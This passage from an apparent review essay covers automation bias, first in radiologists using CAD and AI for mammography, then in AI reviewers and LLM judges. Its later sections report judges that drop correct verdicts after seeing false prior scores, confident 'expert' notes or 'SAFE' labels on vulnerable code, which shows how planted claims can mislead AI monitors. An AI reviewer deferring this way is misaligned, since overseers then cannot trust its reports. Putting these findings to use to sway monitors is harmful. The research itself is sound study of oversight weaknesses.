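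Readers recalled fewer of the women whose cancers the AI had missed, and also fewer of the healthy women whose images it had wrongly marked. Only the AI's silence looks harmful, but both changes were towards fewer recalls. If the marks had simply pulled readers towards the AI's opinion, false marks should have led to more recalls.

The fixed order of the readings is one possible explanation for both results. Everyone read without AI first, so something other than the AI may have made readers more cautious about recalling patients in the second round. Perhaps they remembered some cases or had become used to the test. A general change of this kind would also have lowered recalls of the 26 correctly marked cancers. Randomly varying the order would have separated this change from the effect of the AI.

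The scores attached to the marks may be another part of the explanation. AuntMinnie reproduces one normal mammogram on which the AI marked three regions, two with scores of 35% and one with a score of 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall on this image without AI, but only two did with it. The researchers counted the AI's marks as false alarms because they highlighted normal tissue, but a score of 35% could have reassured a reader who was already worried about that tissue. If so, specificity was higher partly because readers deferred to the AI's low scores rather than because they rejected its alarms.

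The result for missed cancers agrees with the CAD experiments, but its size is uncertain because it rests on ten readers and 14 cancers. Some of those cancers may also have had marks elsewhere in the image, so the result may not come only from images the computer left unmarked. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports further limitations that the researchers acknowledged: they tested one vendor's software, and the readers had little experience of using AI.

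More experience might not help. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to an accurate system may not notice if its performance changes after a software update. Alberdi and colleagues' readers faced a similar situation when their tool began to miss more cancers. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of representative cases.

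### Shortened search or reinterpretation

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways an unmarked image could lead a reader to miss a cancer. The reader might stop searching too soon and never notice the cancer, or might notice a suspicious sign, see that the tool has not marked it and decide that it is harmless. In the second case the reader is using CAD for diagnosis, which is not its purpose. Requiring a full search before the marks appear would address the first problem, but it would not address the second unless readers also had to record a verdict before seeing the marks.

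Recall decisions alone can't show whether readers searched unmarked images less thoroughly or required stronger evidence before recalling a patient. A reader who gave half of the unmarked images only a cursory look would recall about half as many cancers and half as many normal cases. A reader who searched every image fully but required stronger evidence would also recall fewer of both. Either explanation could account for the results of Alberdi and colleagues' studies, in which readers recalled unmarked cancers 46% of the time without CAD and 21% with it, and falsely recalled unmarked normal cases 12% of the time without CAD and 6% with it.

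Eye tracking can help explain why a reader missed a cancer because it records whether they looked at it. Researchers commonly sort missed cancers into three types: search errors, where the reader never looked at the lesion; recognition errors, where the reader looked only briefly; and decision errors, where the reader looked for longer but did not report it.

Gommers used this classification in an experiment with 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate, their gaze covered less of the breast (9.5% instead of 11.1%), and they looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). Gommers notes that earlier eye-tracking studies of CAD also found that readers paid more attention to marked areas and looked at less of the rest.

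When the AI rated a mammogram as low risk, the radiologists read it in 20.1 seconds on average, compared with 25.1 seconds without AI. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release about the experiment, Gommers says that a low score probably reassured them. This is evidence that a low-risk rating from an AI can shorten a search. None of the low-risk mammograms contained a cancer, so the faster reading missed none, and the experiment can't show how many it would miss when the AI is wrong.

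Decision errors were the most common type in both conditions, making up 57% of missed cancers without AI and 71% with it, although the difference was not significant. Radiologists had therefore looked at most of the missed cancers for some time, so the AI could have influenced how they interpreted what they saw. In one possible example, a cancer that the AI rated as intermediate risk, eight of the 12 radiologists recalled the woman without AI and only four did with it. But on the other three cancers with that rating, total recalls rose from 14 to 15 with AI, so this case may not be typical.

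Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking data give some support to the idea that readers shorten their search. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, which the researchers interpret as "reduced search effort". But a drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why sensitivity fell by almost half, and the fixation rate doesn't show whether readers looked at the cancer. Fixations also became 0.02 seconds shorter. AuntMinnie reports this change for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports it for the normal cases with false marks, and Hall quotes them as attributing it to a more superficial review of those marks.

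The early CAD experiments provide better evidence that marks can divert attention. Poller and colleagues found that raising the number of false marks from 0.5 to 2 per image reduced detection in unmarked areas. When a tool marks more normal tissue, the absence of a mark is slightly weaker evidence that an area is normal. A radiologist who used that absence rationally to reinterpret ambiguous signs should therefore have detected about as much as before, or more. The additional marks probably distracted this reader, who was deliberately ignoring them.

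Another paper by Zheng's group, reprinted in Gur's *Remote Patient Management in a Mammographic Screening Environment in Underserved Areas* (2002), also suggests that CAD affects how readers search. It reports that the quality of the CAD marks did not affect how well readers classified masses as benign or malignant once they had detected them. But a reader must first decide whether a faint shadow is a mass at all, and the absence of a mark could influence that decision.

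An experiment led by the physician Stephen Taplin, which used 341 mammograms, provides some evidence for reinterpretation. Patient Care Online's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* reports that when CAD failed to mark a visible lesion, doctors were less likely to recommend further evaluation than when they worked without CAD. Taplin thought the doctors might have been trusting the computer's interpretation over their own. But readers can fail to notice a visible lesion, so a shortened search could also explain the result. Both mechanisms probably contribute, though their relative importance is unclear. The most direct test would be to track readers' eyes on cancers that a tool had left unmarked and count the search, recognition and decision errors.

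The balance may also differ between readers. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes that supposedly came from an AI, then without them at least two weeks later. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs than they did without boxes. Gommers instead found a narrower search in mammography.

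Twelve of the X-rays contained a lesion but no box. One radiologist found eight of these lesions in the session without boxes and only two in the session with them. The other two did slightly better with boxes: one found eight instead of seven, and the other found seven instead of five. The sessions ran in the reverse order of those in Taib and colleagues' study, so a general reluctance to recall patients in the second round can't explain the first radiologist's result. That radiologist also read the fastest and agreed with the display on 95% of all cases, compared with 71% and 77% for the others.

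Matsumoto and colleagues told all three radiologists that the AI's sensitivity and specificity were both 80%. In this experiment, the absence of a box was strong evidence that an X-ray had no lesion. Only 20% of the X-rays without a box contained one, compared with 67% of the whole set, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.13. Two of the radiologists still found as many unmarked lesions as they did when reading alone. Three people are too few to estimate how common such resistance is, but the results suggest that an average across readers can hide large differences in how much each one defers to the AI.

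## False marks, wrong verdicts and the net effect of computer aids in clinics

Readers can check a false mark more easily than a missing one. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers even recalled fewer healthy women when the AI had wrongly marked their images. But false marks still sometimes influence readers, and some aids give a verdict, which is much harder to check than a mark.

### Marks on harmless areas

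The British trial of R2 ImageChecker found that CAD made no significant difference to readers' recall decisions. But a recall decision covers the whole case, and a reader can recall a woman with cancer because of a harmless shadow elsewhere in the image. In *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) therefore re-examined the trial's paper forms, on which readers had drawn each feature they noticed and rated its suspicion from 1 to 5. They traced the drawings, the CAD marks and the true locations of the cancers onto transparencies to see which coincided. Their main analyses cover 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall.

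| Area of the image | Change with CAD in how often readers noted it | Change with CAD in how often they rated it 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, falsely marked | +12.3 points | +4.9 points |
| Cancer, correctly marked | +1.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Cancer, unmarked or given the wrong type of mark | −4.7 points | −3.7 points |

False marks made readers more suspicious of harmless tissue. The 4.9-point rise measures the harm better than the 12.3-point rise, since readers may have noted some marked areas only to record that they had checked them. A rating of 3 or higher meant the reader thought the area might justify a recall.

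False marks also raised suspicion more than correct ones did, even in a second calculation that put the gain for correctly marked cancers at 2.8 points. This may be partly because readers already find many cancers without help, which leaves less room for improvement. Alberdi and colleagues add that some of the harm may be a side effect of CAD working as intended, because it leads readers to examine more features and they will misjudge some of them.

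The extra suspicion did not lead to more recalls for the wrong reason. Readers recalled women because of a harmless area alone 196 times with CAD and 196 times without it, about 13.5% of all recalls in these cases. But every woman in this analysis had cancer, so the analysis can't show how many healthy women readers would have sent for tests because of false marks.

Alberdi and colleagues hold that a mark should only show where to look. When Alberdi repeated this view at a conference, a radiologist in the audience objected that raising suspicion "is exactly what CAD is for", according to AuntMinnieEurope. A mark can indeed be evidence of cancer, but how much weight to give it depends on how many false marks the software also makes.

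### Why readers dismiss correct marks

Readers can also give marks too little weight. Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, had eight radiologists read 300 mammograms with and without CAD. Sixty-six of these came from women whose cancers radiologists had missed in the clinic. CAD raised both sensitivity and the recall rate by about a tenth, but the radiologists ignored 71% of the correct marks.

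According to *Imagers prove too hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, an earlier conference report on the study in Diagnostic Imaging, sensitivity rose from 58% to 64%, and recalls among the 234 healthy women rose from 76 to 85. The software made about 600 false marks, two per case, and the radiologists rightly ignored most of them.

In the clinic, a radiologist who dismisses a mark is almost always right. Joshua Fenton and colleagues estimated that radiologists must consider about 2,000 false marks for every cancer the software marks, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study questions accuracy of breast CAD* (2007). Fenton's data had about one cancer per 183 mammograms, so even two false marks per mammogram would mean at least 365 false marks for each cancer marked.

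This ratio affects how suspicious the marked tissue has to look. A reader might recall a woman when the chance of cancer at the marked spot reaches one in five, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the odds start at 1 to 365, the tissue's appearance must multiply them by about 91. In Nishikawa's test set, if the software marked each of the 69 cancers once, the odds started at 69 to 600 and the appearance had to multiply them by only about 2.2. A reader who still required the clinical factor of 91 in the test would reject correct marks on many subtle cancers.

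Frequent false marks could teach this habit because readers get so little correction. Each dismissal seems to confirm that marks are unimportant, and a reader who wrongly dismisses one may not find out for months or years. In an exploratory analysis by Alberdi and colleagues, correct marks helped most of the less effective readers, but the most effective 10–20% became more likely to misjudge moderately difficult cancers that CAD had marked. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that these readers may have developed an instinctive rule that a mark on a slightly suspicious feature makes it less suspicious.

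Some evidence suggests that readers use the pattern of marks to decide which ones to dismiss. The radiologists in Nishikawa's study were twice as likely to reject a correct mark if the cancer was visible in two views of the breast but CAD had marked it in only one. Such cancers are often subtle, though, so the radiologists may have examined the spot and judged it harmless. To show that false marks cause this habit, researchers would have to vary the number of false marks while keeping the correct marks the same.

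Readers don't necessarily trust a more accurate tool either. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* describes a trial with nearly 55,000 women in which radiologists were up to three times more likely to trust a human's opinion than an AI's, although the AI detected more cancers.

### When the aid suggests a verdict

Readers defer much more in experiments where the aid offers a conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

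| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists then chose the wrong category more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, so false alarms can sway radiologists when the aid presents them as verdicts.

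Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones and had no readings without suggestions, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. A wrong category doesn't always change a patient's care, since BI-RADS 1 and 2 both lead back to routine screening.

Some of the deference was reasonable, too. After ten correct suggestions out of ten, a radiologist with no other information could expect about 11 in 12 of the later ones to be right, but only 28 of 40 were. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that this error rate is far above that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. He concludes that the experiment shows wrong advice can sway radiologists but doesn't estimate how large the effect is in routine screening.

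*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) did include a reading without AI. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. In the last three sessions, each image was labeled "Normal" or "Abnormal", and the experimenter also read the label aloud. The labels supposedly came from AI, but the researchers had chosen them and made 12 of them wrong.

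The five radiologists in the analysis missed the four cancers labelled "Normal" 2.7% of the time without AI and 33.0% of the time with the label. They recommended unnecessary scans for the eight healthy patients labelled "Abnormal" 51.4% of the time without AI and 86.0% with it. This second rate fell slightly, to 80.5%, in a session where the radiologists believed that nobody would keep the AI's results. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels safer when its opinion is on record.

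### What the form of an annotation changes

As in code review, a verdict takes more work to check than a location. A radiologist who doubts a suggested category has to rate the whole mammogram again, and if the suggestion is only slightly wrong, nothing in the image may clearly contradict it.

Sánchez offers a similar explanation for why AI has helped more with finding abnormalities in images than with open-ended diagnosis. In a trial he describes, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written cases, doctors with access to it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. Sánchez hypothesizes that the doctors may not have known when to accept the model's advice, because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test this.

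An experiment on brain scans suggests that experienced readers can resist false location marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, with and without AI annotations. On some scans, the AI marked harmless variations in artery shape. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times.

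By contrast, the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study often accepted wrong categories. This fits the idea that expertise protects readers better when they can check a claim directly. But the two experiments also used different images, tasks and measures of error, so the form of the annotation is only one possible reason for the difference.

Bernstein and colleagues compared labels with and without boxes on the same images. In the last session, the word "Abnormal" came with a box around the suspicious area. The share of cancers labelled "Normal" that were missed fell significantly, from 33.0% without boxes to 20.7% in the session with them. The rate of unnecessary scans fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, which was not significant.

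The improvement was clearest on images that had no box. A cancer labelled "Normal" looked the same in both sessions, so no box made that wrong verdict easier to check. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved radiologists effort, which left them more attention for the apparently normal ones. Practice could also explain the improvement, because the session with boxes always came last. With five radiologists and four missed cancers, the change amounts to only two or three of 20 readings.

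The comparison was also between a verdict alone and a verdict with a location. None of these experiments compares a location alone with a verdict alone on the same images, which would be the most useful test for deciding what to pass to the next reviewer.

### More recalls in American clinics

Fenton and colleagues studied CAD in ordinary practice, using 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three American states. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during that time. According to Diagnostic Imaging, CAD led to 32% more recalls and 20% more biopsies, with no clear effect on early detection of invasive cancer. The researchers estimated that for every additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, 156 had a false recall and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy.

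Readers who distrust a tool can still do harm by following it occasionally. Radiologists ignore most CAD marks, but the marks can still cause many recalls because healthy women vastly outnumber women with cancer. If 1,000 women have two false marks each, a radiologist who accepts just 1% of the marks could recall up to 20 more healthy women. At the rate in Fenton's data, those 1,000 women would have only five or six cancers among them, and the radiologist would probably find most of these without CAD.

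A larger American study in 2011, covering 1.6 million mammograms from 684,956 women, had similar results. Radiology Today reports that CAD lowered specificity without improving the detection rate. Invasive cancers were also no smaller or less advanced at diagnosis when radiologists used CAD.

These studies were observational, so facilities with CAD may have differed from the others in their patients or radiologists. Fenton's team did not separate radiologists by experience, although CAD may help less experienced readers more. A much smaller comparison avoided differences between readers by following the same four radiologists at a practice with CAD and a hospital without it. They recalled slightly more women at the practice with CAD, but the difference was not significant, according to Ridley's *How will AI impact image interpretation process?*.

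The rise in false recalls is better established than the lack of a gain in detection. Nishikawa told Radiology Today that CAD is hard to evaluate in clinics partly because few women have a cancer that the radiologist would otherwise miss. Even a useful tool would add few detections, so researchers could easily overlook the benefit.

### The Swedish trial

Newer AI has done better in a randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results from about 106,000 Swedish women. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

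The radiologists could see the score for every mammogram in the AI group, as well as marks on suspicious areas if the score was 8 or higher. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had worked in the field for more than five years, according to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026).

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, were 12% less common with AI. That difference was not statistically significant, but the result was enough to show that the AI workflow was no more than 20% worse than standard screening, the margin set in advance.

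ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. That is 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI (82 versus 93). Many of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have appeared within two years, yet detecting them still raised the measured sensitivity. If the AI group had had the same total number of screen-detected and interval cancers as the control group, 355, its 82 interval cancers would imply a sensitivity of about 77%.

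Finding slow-growing cancers earlier may still save lives, but it can also lead to treatment for tumours that would never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or such overdiagnosis.

The trial also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from radiologists seeing the AI's results. The AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and it also gave them scores and marks. A third group, in which readers were assigned the same way but couldn't see the scores and marks, would have separated the two effects.

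### Better on average, worse where the AI is wrong

An aid can improve readers' overall results even if it makes them miss more of the cancers it fails to mark. Alberdi and colleagues' 2008 data show how the gains and losses can cancel out. CAD had correctly marked 48 of the 82 cancerous areas, and readers identified these as suspicious 2.0 percentage points more often with CAD. They identified the other 34 areas 3.7 points less often. The average change, a drop of 0.4 points, was not significant and masked the two opposite effects. With the same effects on marked and unmarked areas, CAD would have had to mark about 65% of the areas correctly, instead of 59%, for the gains and losses to balance.

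A modern tool that marks more cancers can more easily make up for those it causes readers to miss. RSNA described a study in which commercial AI missed 14% of 1,097 cancers. Suppose using the AI lowers readers' sensitivity on the cancers it misses by 32 percentage points, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment. Out of 1,000 cancers, the AI would miss 140, and readers would miss about 45 of these that they would have found alone. To offset this, the AI would have to help them find 45 more of the other 860, a gain of just over five points. Any larger gain would improve overall sensitivity, but the 45 women whose cancers readers missed because of the AI would still be worse off.

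Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) observed this kind of trade-off in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, though overall sensitivity fell in their study. Three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then at least six weeks later with an AI's scores and marks. Each mammogram had two readers, who discussed any suspicious case before deciding on a recall.

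| | Women with cancer recalled (of 379) | Healthy women recalled (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 307 | 124 |
| Radiologists with AI | 284 | 53 |

With AI, the radiologists made 48 more correct decisions overall. They found 16 cancers they had previously missed but missed 39 they had previously found. The AI flagged cancer less readily than the radiologists had, and their results moved towards its own. After seeing its results, individual readers changed a suspicious reading to a clear one 168 times and a clear reading to a suspicious one only six times. Of the 168 readings they cleared, 57 were of women with cancer.

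The Swedish trial's workflow could put a similar group of women at risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, tested the version of the AI used in the trial. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45.0% of interval cancers. In the trial, a mammogram with a lower score would have gone to one reader instead of two, and that reader would have seen the score. Many of the lower-scored interval cancers may have been invisible at screening, since ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted only 20–30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. But some were probably visible, and the lower score could have led the only reader to dismiss them.

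The trial's researchers could look for this effect by running the same AI on the control group's mammograms and comparing how often radiologists in each group found the cancers that the AI scored low. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that an English trial announced in November 2026 will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. If it includes women screened without AI, that trial could provide many more low-scored cancers to compare.

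## What AI reviewers do when shown an earlier score or label

Experimenters can show an AI reviewer the same item hundreds of times and vary only the earlier result. Like the radiologists, AI reviewers change their verdicts in these tests, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

### Failing scores on unchanged texts

Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5 under three prompts: one with no history, one with a revision notice, and one that added an attempt number and an earlier score to the notice. GPT-5.2 had written the texts, which were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, to be competent but not exceptional. The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

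| Model | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.001 | −5.7 points |
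| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.001 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 points |

The table compares the full history with no history. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the full history, but for two of them the drop was tiny. Resistance did not consistently increase with model size, since the smallest Llama model's scores changed most and the middle one's changed least. Claude's interval is wide because its response varied a lot from text to text.

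A small change in score can matter when many texts are close to the pass mark. Gemma's average score fell by 0.07, and its pass rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. In a loop that sends failed drafts back for revision, one low score could make the next draft more likely to fail even if it is good enough.

A score for an earlier draft is weak evidence about a revised one, though the models may have had good reason to mark the texts down because the prompt presented the score as genuine. Texts that already had top marks could only go down, but scores also fell for texts that had room to rise. Among the 60 combinations of model and text with a blind average between 3 and 4.5, 50 fell, and the average change was −0.23.

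Scores also change with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter, which gives a baseline for these effects. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reordered the descriptions of the score levels or replaced the digits 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals. GPT-4o's scores rose or fell by 0.16 to 0.34 points on average. The drops for GPT-4.1 and Claude in the table are larger than these changes, while those for Gemma and the two larger Llama models are much smaller. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differed.

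### Whether the value of the earlier score matters

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and some providers reveal these probabilities. Kapetanovic and colleagues used them to see how GPT-4.1 chose the first digit of its score. They picked one creative-writing text on which the earlier score had a strong effect. Without an earlier score in the prompt, the model gave "5" a probability of 93% and "4" a probability of 7%. With one, the probability of "4" rose to almost 100%, and it was practically the same whether the earlier score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9.

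Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like response, in which the presence of the history matters more than the number in it. The smallest Llama model partly showed the same pattern. The two larger ones hardly reacted to the history, so they provide no evidence for or against it.

However, looking only at the first digit can miss part of the effect. GPT-4.1's average score with the history was 4.36, so many of its scores must have had decimals, and the decimals could have varied with the earlier score without changing the first digit.

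The value of the earlier score clearly did affect GPT-4.1's scoring of another text, a summary that Kapetanovic and colleagues used to test remedies. With the ordinary prompt, the model's score rose by about 0.27 points for every extra point in the earlier score. A straight line with that slope gives an average of 3.4 after an earlier score of 1 and 4.2 after a score of 3.9. The blind average was 4.25, so an earlier score just below the pass mark would have had almost no effect on this text. Because the attempt number was always 2, this test is the study's best evidence that the earlier score itself influenced the model.

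The revision notice also lowered the average on the creative-writing text from 5.00 to 4.80 before any score appeared. Removing the score but keeping the notice might therefore leave some of the bias.

### Wrong labels on real messages

The compliance data show how the reviewer responds to a category instead of a score. Llama 3 8B, an older model, had classified 441 marketing messages, 219 correctly and 222 wrongly according to human labels. GPT-4.1 then reviewed them.

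| The 222 messages that Llama had misclassified | Blind | Revision notice | Llama's wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 corrected the error | 21.62% (48) | 22.97% (51) | 11.26% (25) |
| GPT-4.1 repeated the same error | 65.77% (146) | 65.77% (146) | 81.53% (181) |

Seeing the wrong label cut corrections by almost half. The notice alone had no such effect, so the drop came from what the full history added. But GPT-4.1 repeated two-thirds of the errors even without seeing the earlier labels, which means that most of the repeated errors came from the two models making the same mistakes, and deference to the label accounted for 35 more.

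For the 219 messages that Llama had classified correctly, Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label instead of Llama's. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% when judging blind to 68.5%, and 17 of its 167 correct blind verdicts switched to the label shown.

These results don't prove that the pipeline should hide Llama's labels from GPT-4.1. In normal use, GPT-4.1 would see correct labels on the 219 messages that Llama classified correctly, and the experiment never tested that. Without seeing the labels, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 messages, slightly fewer than Llama, so giving Llama's labels some weight would have been reasonable. GPT-4.1 corrected 23 fewer of Llama's errors when it saw the labels. Without them, it misjudged 52 messages that Llama had classified correctly. Showing the labels would still improve overall accuracy if correct labels fixed more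 than 23 of those 52.

The scoring experiment has a similar gap. It used only failing scores, so it can't show whether a high earlier score would lead a judge to pass a bad text, which is the more dangerous error in a safety review. The compliance data also come from a single company, and newer models have replaced all the main ones tested.

### Newer reviewers that can check for themselves

A reviewer that can run code and open files has less need to rely on an earlier verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier verdict still biases such reviewers. The four judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as fixing a bug or moving records between databases, and could use tools to inspect the agent's work. Automatic checks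 determined the correct answer.

Brown and colleagues had each AI judge assess an item three times without a note and took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a note saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict, either that some of the task's requirements were unmet or that all were met. The note overturned some of every judge's correct verdicts in each of the five sets of tasks, up to 40% of them. A few of these changes may be random, since the majority verdict can differ between two rounds of three assessments by chance.

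In one example, the judge queried a database and confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 records. It scored the work 0.99 out of 1 without the note and 0.70, a failing score, with it.

It can be reasonable to doubt one's own conclusion when a confident expert disagrees, and the judges did give some weight to the source and wording of a claim. When Sonnet 4.6 had to list the errors in failed work, claims from an expert influenced it most and claims from an earlier language-model judge least, though even those had a substantial effect. Claims that used "definitely" influenced it more than claims that used "might". But Brown and colleagues found that a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

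In other comparisons, a note that named a reviewer without giving an opinion had about the same effect as meaningless text of the same length. Asking Sonnet 4.6 to check for an error influenced it much less than telling it that the error was there. A claim had about twice as much effect in the system prompt, which contains the judge's general instructions, or in a final user message as in the middle of the record of the agent's work.

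False claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success in four of the five sets of tasks. Liu and Gao found the opposite for most of their code auditors, which were misled more by false assurances. The difference may lie in how specific the claims were. Liu and Gao's notes described particular operations in the code, so a model could look for the fault and find that it wasn't there. The expert's note didn't identify which requirement was supposedly unmet, so a judge couldn't easily rule out the fault.

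The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they took more steps to investigate. Difficult tasks probably take more steps and also leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't mean that checking made the judges more deferential. The two open-weight judges changed correct verdicts less often when they took more steps.

### A moved threshold or worse discrimination

An earlier label can shift a reviewer's threshold, make the reviewer worse at telling good items from bad, or do both. Shahriar and colleagues could measure both effects because they tested eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 harmless counterparts. In one version of the prompt, they told the models that an automated security analysis had marked the function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". In a milder version, they told the models that the code had or had not passed its security checks.

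The table shows how many percentage points more functions each model flagged with the alarming label than with the reassuring one.

| Model | Explicit verdict: vulnerable code | Explicit verdict: sound code | Check result: vulnerable code | Check result: sound code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +40.9 | +44.6 | +20.4 | +18.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 | +10.1 | +12.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +27.7 | +24.4 | +9.7 | +8.5 |
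| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25.4 | +20.3 | +16.6 | +21.8 |
| LLaMA 4 | +9.2 | +9.3 | +9.7 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +5.3 | +7.8 | +16.1 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9.4 | −13.5 | +21.6 | +22.3 |

Six models followed both the explicit verdict and the milder label. GPT 5.2 moved away from the explicit verdict, flagging 81% of vulnerable functions when they were marked "VULNERABLE" and about 90% when they had no label. Mistral also moved away from the explicit verdict, but it followed the milder label. Shahriar and colleagues don't know why some models move away from a label.

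In most rows, the changes for vulnerable and sound code are similar. Across all of Shahriar and colleagues' experiments, including those that varied the supposed author or the wording of the task, each extra point in the detection rate came with 0.994 extra points in the false positive rate. They compare this to turning a volume knob on the models' willingness to flag code.

A more direct test of this is d′ ("d-prime"), which estimates the gap, in standard deviations, between a reviewer's average suspicion of defective items and of sound ones. A reviewer that guesses has a d′ of 0. In the standard model, changing the threshold for flagging an item doesn't change d′. The values below are calculated from the published rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

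| Label shown to Claude | Vulnerable functions flagged | Sound functions flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 63.4% | 0.27 |
| "SAFE" | 61.1% | 51.3% | 0.25 |
| "VULNERABLE" | 89.2% | 83.7% | 0.26 |

The labels changed how often Claude flagged code by up to 32 percentage points but had almost no effect on its d′. Gemini's d′ was also about 0.6 with either label, even though the "did not pass" label raised its false positives twice as much as its detections. Detections had little room to rise because Gemini already flagged about 89% of vulnerable functions with the "passed" label.

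This is good evidence that the labels moved the threshold, but weaker evidence that they did no harm to discrimination. Claude's d′ of 0.27 is close to guessing, so it had little ability to lose. The d′ may be low partly because the prompt told the models not to write out their reasoning before answering and limited explanations to ten words. If a reviewer can barely tell sound code from vulnerable code, anything that influences it will make it flag more or less of both. The same labels might affect a stronger reviewer differently.

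A shift in a reviewer's threshold is enough to cause harm. The "SAFE" label raised the share of vulnerabilities Claude missed by 12 percentage points compared with no label. For five of the six models that followed both kinds of label, an explicit "SAFE" verdict lowered detection by 11 points on average. A statement that the code had passed its checks lowered it by only about three points on average, and DeepSeek's detection rose slightly. Alarming labels in either form raised detection by about eight points.

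Labels also mattered more for defects that are hard to see, so reviewers seem to defer most where a second opinion would be most useful. Explicit verdicts changed detection by an average of 19.7 points for vulnerabilities that require following the program's state, such as a division by zero, compared with 12.6 points for those with recognizable patterns, such as freeing the same memory twice.

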